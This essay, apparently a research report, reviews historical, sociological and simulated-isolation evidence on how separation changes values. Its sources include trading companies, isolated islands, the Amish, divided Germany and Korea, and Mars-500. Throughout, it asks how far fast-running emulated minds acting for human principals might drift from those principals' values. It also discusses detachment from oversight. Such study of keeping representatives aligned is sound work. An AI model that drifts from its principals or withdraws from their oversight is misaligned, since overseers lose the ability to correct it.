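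Many Hudson's Bay Company men formed families with Indigenous women, although the company's London committee long tried to forbid it, and some stayed in North America when their service ended. The Spanish crown was worried enough about such ties that it forbade its senior colonial judges to marry local women without permission. The rule shows that the king's advisers feared the effects of these marriages, but not how often those effects occurred, and they may have feared ordinary favouritism towards in-laws rather than a change in values.

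These cases are strong evidence that living far away changed some people's values. How many people changed is unknown, because the studies of trading companies measured voyages, contracts and desertions, but not what employees cared about before they left and after years away. People who embraced life in Hyderabad or on Hudson Bay may also have been unusually open to it before they arrived.

Many of the Englishmen who made fortunes in India went home and spent them on country houses and seats in Parliament, which ambitious men who had never left England also wanted. The records therefore strongly support the claim that slow communication makes representatives harder to control, but only weakly support the claim that it changes what they value.

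### How these agents differed from fast minds

The trading companies' employees lived no faster than their employers. When a captain came home after two years, the directors had also lived through two years. A mind at *k* = 1,000 that waited 12 hours for each answer would experience a similar wait, about 500 days, but it would live through a whole career while its principals hardly changed. The historical cases are a reasonable guide to the effect of a single long wait, but much less of a guide to what happens when one side lives through far more time than the other.

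Most of these agents also expected to go home, so the threat of dismissal and disgrace was effective, and they had a reason to keep up with their families and with opinion in Britain or Spain. A fast mind whose friends and colleagues were all fast might care much less about its reputation among ordinary people, though its principals could still threaten to stop paying for its hardware.

The overseas communities were small, and newcomers from home kept replacing their members. The Hudson's Bay Company usually hired men for three to five years, and between 15% and 20% of the East India Company's men died in a typical sailing season. A post on Hudson Bay was therefore full of people who had grown up in Britain, even if some renewed their contracts several times. To replace a staff every five subjective years at *k* = 1,000, principals would need a full set of recruits every 44 hours.

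When these men did take up new customs, they usually took them from a larger society that already existed. Kirkpatrick, for example, adopted the manners of the Hyderabad court. Fast minds would have no older fast society to join, so a community of them would have to develop new customs itself.

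## Cultural change in small isolated communities

Some human communities have developed their customs largely by themselves, because they lived on remote islands or kept apart on purpose. Their separation lasted for generations, so they are better evidence about long separation than traders and officials are. Tasmania was isolated from mainland Australia for about ten thousand years, which a society at *k* = 1,000 would live through in one calendar decade. Values are much harder to trace than tools, which archaeologists can date, or words, which linguists can count. If values changed about as fast as tools or words, those rates would help predict how far a fast society's values would move.

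### Tasmania's lost tools

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, over a land bridge from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and left them on an island 200 kilometres from the mainland. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items, and they hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn-bark canoes.

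Tasmanians seem to have had fewer tools than their ancestors. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones became rarer from about 5,000 years ago and were gone by 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors wrote that Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting and refused gifts of it, though they readily accepted other gifts.

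The Tasmanians' disgust at fish is the closest thing in their record to a change in values, but nobody knows how it arose. They might have stopped fishing because they had come to dislike fish, or they might have come to dislike fish after generations without eating it. One archaeologist doubts that they ever fished, and thinks the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered.

Henrich's explanation for the lost tools is that too few people were left to learn from. Suppose *N* people are learning to make barbed spears, and all of them copy the best maker. Most do worse than the person they copy, typically by an amount *α*. Their results also vary, by an amount that depends on *β*, so a few do better than their teacher through luck or a useful mistake. The group's average skill, *z̄*, then changes in each generation by

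Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the skill that people lose in copying. The second is larger in bigger groups, because the best of many makers is likely to be better than the best of a few. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided curve that Henrich uses for the learners' results.) Skill declines if *N* is smaller than

e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

A difficult skill for which *α* is eight times *β* needs about 1,670 learners to avoid declining. A pool of 4,000 would improve it by 0.87*β* per generation, while a pool of 800, Henrich's rough figure for Tasmania, would let it decline by 0.74*β*. A slightly easier skill, for which *α* is seven times *β*, needs about 620 learners, so the Tasmanians could have kept improving it. This fits the evidence that they made somewhat better stone tools over the same period that their bone tools disappeared. Learners offset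 the losses by copying the best maker. If they copied someone at random, they would, on average, learn from someone of average skill, and most would end up less skilled than that.

### Whether the model explains the losses

Tasmanians may have had no use for the missing tools. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read, 2006) argues that their tools were sufficient for their tasks, and that people more probably dropped skills because they changed how they got food or what technology they used. Henrich had tried to rule out such explanations by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. People there also lived by hunting seals and gathering shellfish on a cold, windy coast, yet they had bows, seal nets and fishing spears. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The comparison makes it hard to attribute the Tasmanians' simpler tools to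 climate, though the two places could have differed in other ways.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object to the assumption that everyone copies the best maker. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn mainly from their parents. Simulations in which people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, show no link between population size and skill. Henrich had considered learners who sometimes copy a parent and sometimes the best maker. He found that this mixture slowed the change without altering the threshold, but it still required some copying of the best maker. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group whose nets got worse could practise more, trade for food or accept a smaller catch. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues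 reply that the critics misunderstood the research and ignored much of the evidence.

Tests elsewhere give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a summary in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicted toolkits better than population size did. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people learned to make paper planes from earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one participant, but not when they learned from two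 or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. The same article cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian decline itself, arguing that people who had lost simple bone tools were making more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his mechanism would hardly erode emulations' skills. Emulations could duplicate the best spear maker instead of training an apprentice, which would bring *α* close to zero. The mechanism also doesn't apply easily to values. Everyone can see which spear catches more seals, but a community has no similar test of whose attitude to privacy is best. Its members might instead copy whoever was most admired or most useful, which could move their values in any direction.

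### How fast languages replace their words

Linguists once hoped to find a constant rate at which languages change. They used a list of about 200 meanings for which every language should have a word, such as "water" and "hand", and counted how many of the words survived over long periods. Lees (1953), in *The Basis of Glottochronology*, calculated from 13 sets of data that a language keeps about 80.5% of its basic vocabulary per thousand years, give or take 1.8 percentage points. If the rate is constant, the share left after *t* thousand years is

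0.805^*t*.

When two languages separate, both lose words, so after a thousand years they should share about 65% of the list of basic words. With a fast society, nearly all the loss would be on its side, because ordinary speech would hardly change in the meantime. At *k* = 1,000, the fast minds would replace about a fifth of their basic words in one calendar year and nearly nine-tenths in ten years.

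Bergsland and Vogt presented conclusive evidence in 1962 that the rate of word replacement varies greatly between languages, according to *Bases for new methods in glottochronology* (Guy, 1982). Their best-known example is Icelandic, which replaced about 4% of the list of basic vocabulary in a thousand years. Literary Norwegian, which also descends from Old Norse, replaced about 20%. At these rates, Icelandic would keep 66% of the list after ten thousand years, and Norwegian would keep 11%.

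Icelandic was more isolated than Norwegian and changed more slowly. Norwegians traded for centuries with speakers of Low German and lived under Danish rule, and they borrowed many words from both languages. Icelanders had fewer foreigners to borrow from, and they kept copying and reading their medieval sagas. So isolation can preserve a language, at least where people keep reading old texts, but it doesn't preserve every part equally. Icelandic pronunciation has changed more than its spelling, and the accent of an Antarctic crew can begin to shift over a single winter.

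Icelanders' religion changed much more abruptly than their words. Around the year 1000, their assembly decided that everyone would become Christian. It still allowed people to sacrifice to the old gods in private, eat horsemeat and abandon unwanted infants, but withdrew these exceptions within a few decades. In the sixteenth century the Danish king imposed Lutheranism. Both changes owed a lot to pressure from foreign kings, and many people must have converted outwardly before they believed. But their descendants grew up as Christians and then as Lutherans, while still using nearly all the same basic words.

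### Islands with a few founders

In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, an uninhabited island in the South Pacific, with six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women. By 1800, violence and illness had killed all the men except John Adams. He turned to religion and taught the children from the ship's Bible. In 1808, the crew of an American ship found about 35 people living there in a peaceful and devout community. Isolation alone can't easily explain the community's values, because the children might have learned very different ones if another mutineer had outlived Adams.

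Newcomers to Pitcairn could be just as influential. In 1832 Joshua Hill arrived, falsely claimed to represent the British government, and ruled the island for about five years. An American missionary spent five weeks there in 1886 and persuaded almost everyone to become a Seventh-day Adventist, ten years after the church had first sent literature to the island. A society this small can change its religion within a few years because one visitor can talk to everyone in it.

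In 2004 a court on Pitcairn, an island of about 50 people, convicted six of its men of sexual offences against girls, some committed decades earlier. Some islanders said that sex with girls below the legal age was an old local custom, but women who had grown up there described it as abuse. The courts rejected the claim that the men could not have known it was a crime. The community may have come to accept the practice, or people may have been afraid to accuse powerful men. Anyone who asked a small society of fast-running minds what its members valued would face the same uncertainty, because the people who answered might be the ones with power.

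When Britain withdrew its garrison from Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, in 1817, a Scottish corporal named William Glass stayed with his family and two companions. The three men signed an agreement to share their stores and profits equally and not to claim superiority over one another. The sociologist Peter Munch visited with a Norwegian expedition in 1937 and 1938. He found nearly 200 people living with little crime and hardly any government. They strongly disapproved of anyone who tried to give orders.

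These values may have come from the founders, but life on the island also encouraged them, because families needed each other's help to launch boats and no one had much to gain by making enemies. The values also survived nearly two years of close contact with ordinary society in England, after a volcanic eruption forced all the islanders to leave in 1961. The islanders then voted 148 to 5 to go back. That is some evidence that they still preferred their old way of life, though people also wanted their homes back, and a few families later returned to England.

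Both islands had a few founders of mixed origin and saw only occasional ships, yet their early histories were very different. If a project began with a handful of emulations, they could have a similar influence on everyone who came later. But two islands are too few to show how often founders have such influence, and writers have paid them so much attention partly because their histories are unusual.

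### Communities that stay apart on purpose

The Hutterites, a Christian group that began in central Europe in 1528, own almost everything in common. About 50,000 of them live in farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States. When a colony grows to about 150 people, it divides in two, so its members always know one another. Children start communal kindergarten at about age three, and adults usually choose baptism in their twenties. Ministers read out sermons from the seventeenth century instead of writing their own.

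The Hutterites gave up common ownership around 1690, revived it in the 1760s, gave it up again in 1819 and revived it around 1859. Old writings kept the idea available, but reviving the practice took new converts the first time and a determined preacher the second. In the 1870s, about 1,250 Hutterites moved to the United States, and only about a third of them joined communal colonies. The rest took private farms, and most of their descendants joined other churches. Today's Hutterites therefore come mainly from the families who chose common ownership.

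The Amish, who separated from other Swiss and Alsatian Anabaptists in 1693, own property privately but restrict technology. Each congregation of about 30 families has a set of rules, the *Ordnung*, which members review twice a year before communion. When someone wants to use a new device, the congregation considers how it would affect family and community life. Many congregations allow a shared telephone in a shed but not one in the house. Children speak a German dialect at home and leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Members may shun adults who break their baptismal vows, refusing to eat or do business with them.

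About 85% of Amish children eventually join the church. Families often have six or seven children, so the population still doubles roughly every twenty years. Those who leave are probably less attached to the rules than those who stay, so their leaving makes the remaining members more committed on average, even if nobody changes their mind. In the Price equation, this is selection against change. A fast society that let dissenters leave would need somewhere for them to go, and it would lose the members most likely to object if it went wrong.

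The Amish and Hutterites show that people can keep distinctive values for centuries by controlling education, contact and membership, without keeping everything else the same. Hutterites, for example, have kept their attitude to property while adopting modern tractors and computers on their farms. Both groups' values have diverged from the wider public's mainly because the public changed. At *k* = 1,000, a fast society would live through five centuries in six calendar months. Ordinary society would change very little in those six months, so a fast society that kept its original values as successfully would stay close to its principals.

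### When people keep traditions

People have more reason to follow tradition if their world resembles that of their ancestors. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) starts from a simple model of this idea. Each person chooses between two actions, one of which suits the current environment. The right choice brings a benefit *B* and the wrong one a loss of the same size. Some people give up *C* to find out which is right, while traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation and give up nothing. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability *q*, after which either action is equally likely to be right.

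If everybody copied, nobody would notice when the environment changed. As traditionalists become more common, copying therefore becomes less reliable, until both types do equally well. When *q* is below *C*/*B*, the share of traditionalists settles at

(*C* − *qB*) / (*C*(1 − *q*)).

If the effort of finding the right choice cancels half the benefit of making it, 89% of people follow tradition when a shock occurs in one generation out of ten. That share falls to 57% when shocks occur in three generations out of ten, and to zero when they occur in five out of ten.

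Giuliano and Nunn tested this with estimates of how much temperatures varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. They compared these with how strongly people in 75 countries now say they value tradition. Where ancestral climates had been one standard deviation less stable, people rated tradition lower by 36% of a standard deviation. When they compared ethnic groups within the same country, the difference was only about 5%. Descendants of people from unstable climates were also less likely to marry within their ancestral group or speak its language at home.

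The second group of results is much less secure than it first appeared. In a replication, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the article with its code and found 26 coding mistakes. After they corrected the ones they could, nine of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. They did not retest the comparison between countries, which is harder to interpret because countries differ in many other ways.

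Giuliano and Nunn cite Voigtländer and Voth's finding that anti-Semitic attitudes in German towns persisted over 600 years, but less strongly in towns that were more open to trade. *Persistence* (2023), a critical review of seven studies of this kind, concludes that together they provide moderate evidence that ancestors' experiences and values have lasting effects on their descendants. Communities can also change in much less than a generation. English Puritans founded a colony on Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in 1630 and soon turned to large-scale slavery and to privateering, which was licensed piracy against enemy ships. Spain captured the colony only eleven years after it was founded.

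Emulations would enter an environment with less precedent than Providence Island. They would have no inherited custom on whether ending a copy counts as a death, or what someone owes to a copy of themselves. Under the model, they would have little reason to follow tradition on such questions if their circumstances kept changing between subjective generations. But they might face one large change followed by a long stable period, since the outside world would hardly change during each subjective year. In that case they might adopt new customs quickly and then keep them, so people outside would see their values change early and then become hard to change back.

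This applies better to practical customs than to ultimate values. For centuries, people in Latin America boiled maize with limestone or ash without knowing that it prevented pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. No comparable benefit would make one view of copies' deaths correct, so the model can't predict which view emulations would adopt.

### Why tools and words don't give a rate for values

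No study has measured how much of the change in these communities came from each cause. Poor copying may explain the loss of some tools in Tasmania, but it has little to do with how values changed in the other communities. Much of the change in basic words was probably due to chance, since one word for "dog" is as useful as another, although Norwegian shows that contact matters too. Where values or norms visibly changed, adaptation and the influence of a few individuals seem more important. Providence Island's settlers adapted to tempting opportunities in the Caribbean, and John Adams influenced the children on Pitcairn. It was partly luck that Adams survived rather than another man, so even there chance is hard to separate from a founder's influence.

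A single rate of change would also mean something different for values than for words, because abandoned values can return. A language rarely brings back a basic word it has replaced, so linguists can add up the losses. The Hutterites reversed their attitude to common property four times between about 1690 and 1859, but the net change between 1528 and today is zero. Slow change in vocabulary also doesn't imply stable values. Icelanders' vocabulary had barely changed by the summer when their assembly changed the country's religion.

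To measure how fast values diverge, someone would have to repeatedly ask the same questions of a separated group and the society it had left. Nobody did this on Pitcairn or Tristan da Cunha, and it was impossible in ancient Tasmania.

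## Divided nations as natural experiments

Germany comes closer than any island to providing the missing measurement. The Allies divided it in 1945 without asking ordinary Germans, and for the next 45 years the East had a communist government and a planned economy while the West had free elections and markets. After reunification in 1990, interviewers could ask people from both sides the same questions, and ask them again as the two populations got used to living in one country.

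Economists call the division of Germany a natural experiment because events sorted similar people into different conditions, much as a researcher would by tossing a coin. Korea is a second case, with a longer division that hasn't ended. A mind at *k* = 1,000 would live through Germany's 45 years in about 16 calendar days. Ordinary society would change little in those 16 days, but both Germanies changed a great deal, so the gap between them reflects changes on both sides.

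### The gap after 45 years

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln 2006, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007) uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they were unemployed, sick, old, in need of care or supporting a family. The five possible answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". The paper counts the two answers that gave the state the most responsibility as support for the state. It counts people as East German if they had lived in East Germany before reunification, wherever they lived when surveyed.

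The data included about 7,000 sets of answers from East Germans and 11,400 from West Germans. After adjustment for differences such as age, income, education and occupation, East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state, depending on the question.

Some of this was self-interest. Average income in the East was about 80% of the western level and unemployment was roughly twice as high, so people there gained more from public spending. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also allowed for the subsidies each region received, the gap shrank by about a quarter.

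The gap was much wider among older people. East Germans born after 1975 were only 3 to 11 points more likely to favour the state than West Germans of the same age, but for those born in 1930 or earlier the difference was 21 to 49 points. Older West Germans tended to want less from the state than younger ones, while older East Germans tended to want more. One would expect this pattern if each year under communism had some effect. However, the 49-point difference is for financial security in old age. Elderly East Germans had had little chance to build up private savings, so they may have been thinking of their own pensions.

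Answers like these may not reveal values. Two people may care equally about the sick but disagree about whether the state or an insurer will look after them more reliably. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln tested whether one such belief explained the gap between East and West Germans on the state's role. East Germans were 11 points more likely to say that social conditions determined their possibilities in life, but adjusting for that belief reduced the gap only slightly. Other beliefs could still account for some of it.

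The gap is also small compared with the disagreement within each half of the country. In 2017, 48% of East Germans and 35% of West Germans thought that supporting families was the state's job. If the two halves are counted equally, less than 2% of the total variation lies between East and West by the measure used for the island model, and the rest lies within each half.

### How quickly the two halves converged

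Between 1997 and 2002 the gaps narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their answers, and the rest came from younger people replacing older ones in the sample. At that pace, the gaps would have disappeared roughly 20 to 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln called the steady pace a strict assumption, and it turned out to be wrong.

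Interviewers next asked the question in 2017, 27 years after reunification, and all five gaps remained. The adjusted gap on sickness had fallen from 17.8 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, but only to 9.8 over the next 15 years. At that slower pace, it would take another 98 years to close. By the same calculation, the gap on people in need of care would take 208 years, and the gap on families had practically stopped narrowing. Only the gap on unemployment was on course to close roughly on time, by about 2025. The very long figures aren't serious forecasts, because on every question except unemployment the change since 2002 was too small to distinguish from no change.

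This is worse than the random-walk calculation would suggest. That calculation assumed that contact closes a fixed share of the gap each year, which also makes convergence slow down as the gap shrinks. On sickness, the gap closed by about 9% a year between 1997 and 2002, but by only about 1% a year after that. At the earlier rate, it would have been about 3 points in 2017 instead of nearly 10.

Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, there was no statistically detectable convergence after 2002, so nearly all the later narrowing in the full sample came from younger generations replacing older ones. Among about 870 young people born between 1990 and 1999, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to favour the state, though the difference was clear on only two of the five questions. Whether they had been born in an eastern or a western state made no detectable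 difference. Most children of East German parents were presumably born in the East, so the two influences are hard to separate in a sample this small. Still, the result suggests that parents can pass on an attitude to children who never lived under the system that encouraged it, so even generational change may narrow the gap slowly.

However, the sociologist Stefan Svallfors used 1990, 1996 and 2006 data from a different survey and found that East Germans' attitudes to state intervention converged quickly on West Germans', with no difference left among the young. So the speed of convergence depends partly on what people are asked.

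Living among the other group seems to be associated with a smaller gap in opinion. About 7% of the East Germans in the original study had moved to the West, and those who stayed were at least twice as far from West German opinion as those who moved. But the movers were on average 11 years younger, and they may have been less attached to the state before they left. Their answers also didn't get any closer to West Germans' between 1997 and 2002.

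West Germans changed too. On all five questions they favoured the state more in 2017 than in 1997, so some of the convergence came from the larger and richer population moving towards the smaller one. Nobody can say how much of this was due to contact with East Germans, because there was no comparable group of West Germans without that contact. Still, a public that hopes to bring its fast representatives back into line through contact could find its own values moving towards theirs. The public would also have to take part at its own speed, so a gap that opened in 16 days could take decades to close.

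### Differences older than the border

Attributing this gap to communism is justified only if the two halves of Germany were alike beforehand. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that they differed in several important respects. The border the Allies agreed on in 1944 followed the boundaries of old states and provinces with their own histories. County records from the 1920s already show differences along the same line.

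| Before the division | Future East Germany | Future West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar workers, share of labour force (1925) | 47% | 36% |
| Communist vote (December 1924) | 10% | 5% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties (December 1924) | 41% | 25% |
| Protestants, share of population (1925) | 91% | 49% |

Even among the 59 counties that touched the later border, the working-class share was 7 points higher on the eastern side. Some habits that people blame on the communist government predate it. In the decade before 1910, Protestants in the future East took communion about 39 times a year per hundred church members, compared with 55 in the future West.

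About a fifth of the East German population left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The migrants were better educated than the West Germans they joined, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Their departure therefore widened the gap between East and West German views of the state, because it removed sceptics of the state from the East and added them to the West.

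Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that migration alone did not explain the gap. If the gap existed only because different sorts of people had ended up on each side, it should have stayed the same among those people after 1990, but the same people's answers moved closer together between 1997 and 2002. They also pointed to the age pattern, since older East Germans had lived under communism for longer.

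The first argument works for the part of the gap that closed, but not for the part that remained after 2002, which behaves much as an old regional difference would. The age pattern is also less decisive than it looks. Someone born in 1930 could choose in the 1950s whether to leave, while someone born in 1975 could not, so selective migration may have been strongest in the generations where the gap is widest.

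Becker and colleagues conclude only that some of what earlier work attributed to communism may have other causes, which seems right. They don't re-estimate the gap. The effect is still real, but its size is uncertain. It also appears among East Germans who helped bring down the government, whom one might expect to be exceptions. In a 2018 follow-up to the panel, about a fifth of those questioned said they had joined the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, this group too had been more favourable to the state than West Germans on four of the five questions, and probably on the fifth.

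Evidence about expectations is less open to the objection that East and West Germany already differed before division. East Germans grew up with officially stable prices and then saw prices jump after reunification, and decades later they still expected higher inflation than West Germans did. Regional differences dating from the 1920s are unlikely to explain that gap. But an expectation about prices is a belief, and the evidence that division changed people's values is weaker.

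### Refugees from North Korea

Korea started out more uniform than Germany. It had been one kingdom for more than 1,200 years before Japan annexed it in the early twentieth century, and incomes in the north and south were similar before the division. Since the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, ordinary people have hardly been able to cross the border, or to phone or write to anyone on the other side.

*Do Institutions Affect Social Preferences?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2013) compared 205 North Korean refugees with 246 South Korean students in Seoul. Participants made decisions about real money rather than only giving opinions. In one game, each person divided a sum between themselves and an anonymous partner. They did this eight times for each kind of partner, Northern or Southern, and the sum and the cost of giving varied.

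Northerners gave much more than Southerners. Only 4% of Northerners gave nothing to a Northern partner in any of the eight decisions, while 30% of Southerners gave nothing to a Southern one. After adjustment for age and sex, Northerners gave Southern partners a share 19 percentage points larger than Southerners gave each other. The difference fell to about 9 points when Kim and colleagues also adjusted for attitudes such as national identity and trust, but life in the North may have shaped those attitudes, so the adjustment could be removing part of the effect they wanted to measure.

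In another game, people divided money between two strangers and could keep none of it. When both strangers came from the same side of the border, around three-quarters or more of each group split the money equally. So Northerners and Southerners had similar ideas of a fair division, but differed in how much of their own money they would give up to achieve it. In a third game, which measured trust, the two groups behaved alike once the analysis accounted for Northerners' greater generosity.

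The refugees from the North were less self-interested and expressed less support for markets and democracy. Kim and colleagues reported these two main findings again in the final version of the study, published in 2017.

People who escape from North Korea are not typical North Koreans. Kim and colleagues argue that refugees probably like the South more than those who stayed, so the true difference between the two populations should be larger than they measured. This is a reasonable argument about support for markets and democracy, but a much weaker one about generosity, because there is no obvious reason why people who risk an escape should be more selfish than their neighbours. They might be less selfish, or have learned on the journey how much they depended on others.

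The comparison group is also unusual. South Korean students behaved much like American students in similar games, so some of the contrast may be between students and other people. A second round with 72 refugees who were studying at universities gave similar results, which partly answers this worry. Organizers also paid Northerners 30,000 to 50,000 won to take part, compared with 10,000 for Southerners, to cover longer questionnaires and travel. People who have just been promised more money may find it easier to give some away.

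The refugee students had been in the South longer than the other refugees, most of whom had arrived within the previous year and a half, but they didn't behave more like Southerners. This is only a hint that generosity changes slowly after a move, because the students were also younger and better educated.

### Whether separation or government made the difference

The communist governments of East Germany and North Korea controlled schools, newspapers, broadcasting and nearly all jobs, and they taught people what to think about property and the state. North Korean radios and televisions receive only official stations. Most of the change that remains after Becker and colleagues' objections therefore looks like adaptation to new institutions, helped by deliberate teaching, and it would be a mistake to read 15 points in 45 years as the rate at which separated people drift apart. Measuring that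 rate would require a nation divided for decades with the same laws, schools and economy on both sides, which neither Germany nor Korea had.

Even the direction of change is hard to predict from the type of government. North Korea and East Germany both spent decades under communism. North Korean refugees were more generous than Southerners, but in an experiment that Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann ran in the 1990s, East Germans showed less solidarity with anonymous partners than West Germans did. The games were different, which may explain some of the contrast.

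Exposure to the other side's media did not reliably keep people close to it either. Many East Germans could watch West German television. Becker and colleagues describe a study of share ownership in which East Germans who could not receive it later invested more in the stock market than those who could, and so behaved more like West Germans. One possible reason is that viewers were more content with life in the East. This is a small piece of evidence that access to another society's programmes doesn't by itself make people adopt its habits. The same may be true of fast minds with a complete archive of human culture.

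A project running fast minds can choose their institutions more easily than it can avoid isolating them. It could give them the same courts, elections and schools as the society they represent, and the German and Korean results would then give little reason to expect a gap of this size. The match could not be complete, because ordinary law has no rules for minds that an employer can copy or pause.

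## Experiments with isolated crews and small groups

Nobody asked Germans what they expected of the state before the Allies divided the country, so it is hard to say how much of the later gap between East and West Germans was new. Researchers who isolate volunteers can take their first measurement before the isolation begins. But they have to work with small groups and short periods, because few people will agree to live in a sealed chamber for years.

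Space agencies support much of this work, since a crew on its way to Mars would have to manage without quick advice from Earth. They mainly want to know whether such a crew would get along and do its job, so most measurements concern moods, messages and friendships, and only a few concern values.

### Mars-500

On 3 June 2010, three Russian men, two European men and one Chinese man entered a sealed set of chambers in Moscow with a total volume of 550 cubic metres. They stayed until 4 November 2011. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* reports that they resembled astronauts in age, career and education. They could reach the outside only by email or video message. *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* reports that messages were delayed by up to 20 minutes, depending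 on the simulated distance from Earth.

If the delay was 20 minutes each way, a question and its answer took at least 40 minutes. A mind at *k* = 1,000 would experience a 40-minute wait if its supervisor took 2.4 seconds to answer. The crew's isolation was therefore very mild compared with that of a fast mind.

Even so, the crew's relationship with mission control changed. Vadim Gushin and colleagues at the institute that ran the mission studied the crew's messages. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their findings. The crew told mission control less and less about their needs and problems. They made more decisions themselves, relying on their own group's knowledge, values and goals, because they had learned that they could solve most problems without help and without breaking the mission's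 rules.

The researchers call this "detachment", a term from the psychiatrist Nick Kanas and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey. In that account, a crew far from Earth becomes more autonomous and loses sight of the planet, which may lower morale and encourage groupthink, the habit of agreeing with one another instead of considering alternatives.

Trust also suffered on Mars-500, especially during and after a simulated complete loss of communication. Crew members who couldn't get a quick answer began to mistrust mission control. Mission control heard less about conditions on board and so had more trouble giving practical advice, which gave the crew even less reason to ask for any. Both sides increasingly acted on guesses about what the other thought.

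A crew whose aims hadn't changed would also call less often once it understood the equipment, so fewer calls don't imply a change in values. The decline still matters for the random-walk calculation, which assumed that the pull of contact was constant. On Mars-500 that pull seems to have weakened as the crew became more competent, and fast minds would have far more subjective time to become competent.

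### After the delay ended

The same institute later used the same chambers for SIRIUS, a series of simulated flights to the Moon. In 2019, SIRIUS-19 isolated three women and three men, four of them Russian and two American, for 120 days. For the first ten days they could telephone mission control without delay. From day 11 to day 108 every message took five minutes to arrive, and after that they could telephone normally again.

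In the first ten days, the crew and mission control held 320 telephone conversations, lasting 11 hours. In the last ten days, after the communication delay had ended, they held only 34, lasting 1 hour 17 minutes. The crew also sent fewer video messages, down from 200 in the first week to about 115 or 120 a week by the end, and mentioned problems and requests less often.

This suggests that a temporary delay can lead to a lasting habit of self-reliance. However, a crew has many more questions in its first ten days, when everything is unfamiliar, than in its last ten, so calls might have fallen nearly as far without the delay. Supolkina and colleagues also mention mental fatigue as a possible cause. Contact rose again for a while in the ninth and tenth weeks, when four of the crew simulated a Moon landing. People who had turned away from mission control on principle would probably not have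 resumed contact, so the crew may just have called when they had a reason to.

The figures also leave out private communication, which Supolkina and colleagues did not analyse for ethical reasons. A crew member might have said less to mission control while writing to a sister as often as before. For fast representatives, contact with friends and relatives may matter more than contact with a supervisor like mission control, because friends and relatives belong to the society that the representatives are supposed to resemble.

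The men and women in the crew communicated quite differently in the first month, but those differences shrank. Crew members also came to describe one another as more similar to themselves and became more willing to choose each other as workmates. However, they became less willing to spend free time together after the landing split them into two groups.

A second long mission, SIRIUS-21, lasted about eight months, from November 2021 to July 2022. According to *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission*, one woman left early because of an injury, which reduced the crew to five. *When people start getting real*, which surveyed both crews about living in a group, analyses them separately because the missions differed so much in length and tasks. Larger samples come mainly from short stays. *Social support from different sources and its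 relationship with stress in spaceflight analog environments* covers 64 people, but 52 of them spent only 45 days in isolation.

### What crew members cared about

Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (*Personal values and crew compatibility*, 2011) directly measured the values of four Russians, a German and a Frenchman during a 105-day rehearsal for Mars-500. The men filled in a questionnaire about two weeks before the isolation, every month during it, and eight days after it ended. Each time, they rated how similar they were to 21 imaginary people, such as a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things. The researchers used the ratings to calculate scores for ten kinds of value.

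On average, three of the ten values became less important over the six measurements: achievement, benevolence (here, concern for the people one sees often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Their correlations with time were −0.89, −0.81 and −0.85 respectively, where −1 would be a perfectly steady fall.

The correlations show how steadily the crew's universalism, or concern for humanity in general, declined over three and a half months, but not how much. The decline may also not be direct evidence of divergence. The ten average scores add up to almost zero, which suggests that they measure how important each man thought a value was compared with his other values. Universalism could therefore have fallen because something else had become more pressing, even if the men cared about humanity as much as before.

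Food may have been one such thing. Two crew members disliked the fixed diet so much that they lost a lot of weight, and after day 45 the organizers gave them different meals. One of them recalled the others watching with "hungry eyes" while they ate. The crew members who had problems with the food came to rate pleasure more highly. This may be a real change in what they cared about, but better food might have reversed it.

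The study also had no comparison group of similar men living at home, so it can't show how much the scores would have changed anyway, perhaps because the men got used to the questions.

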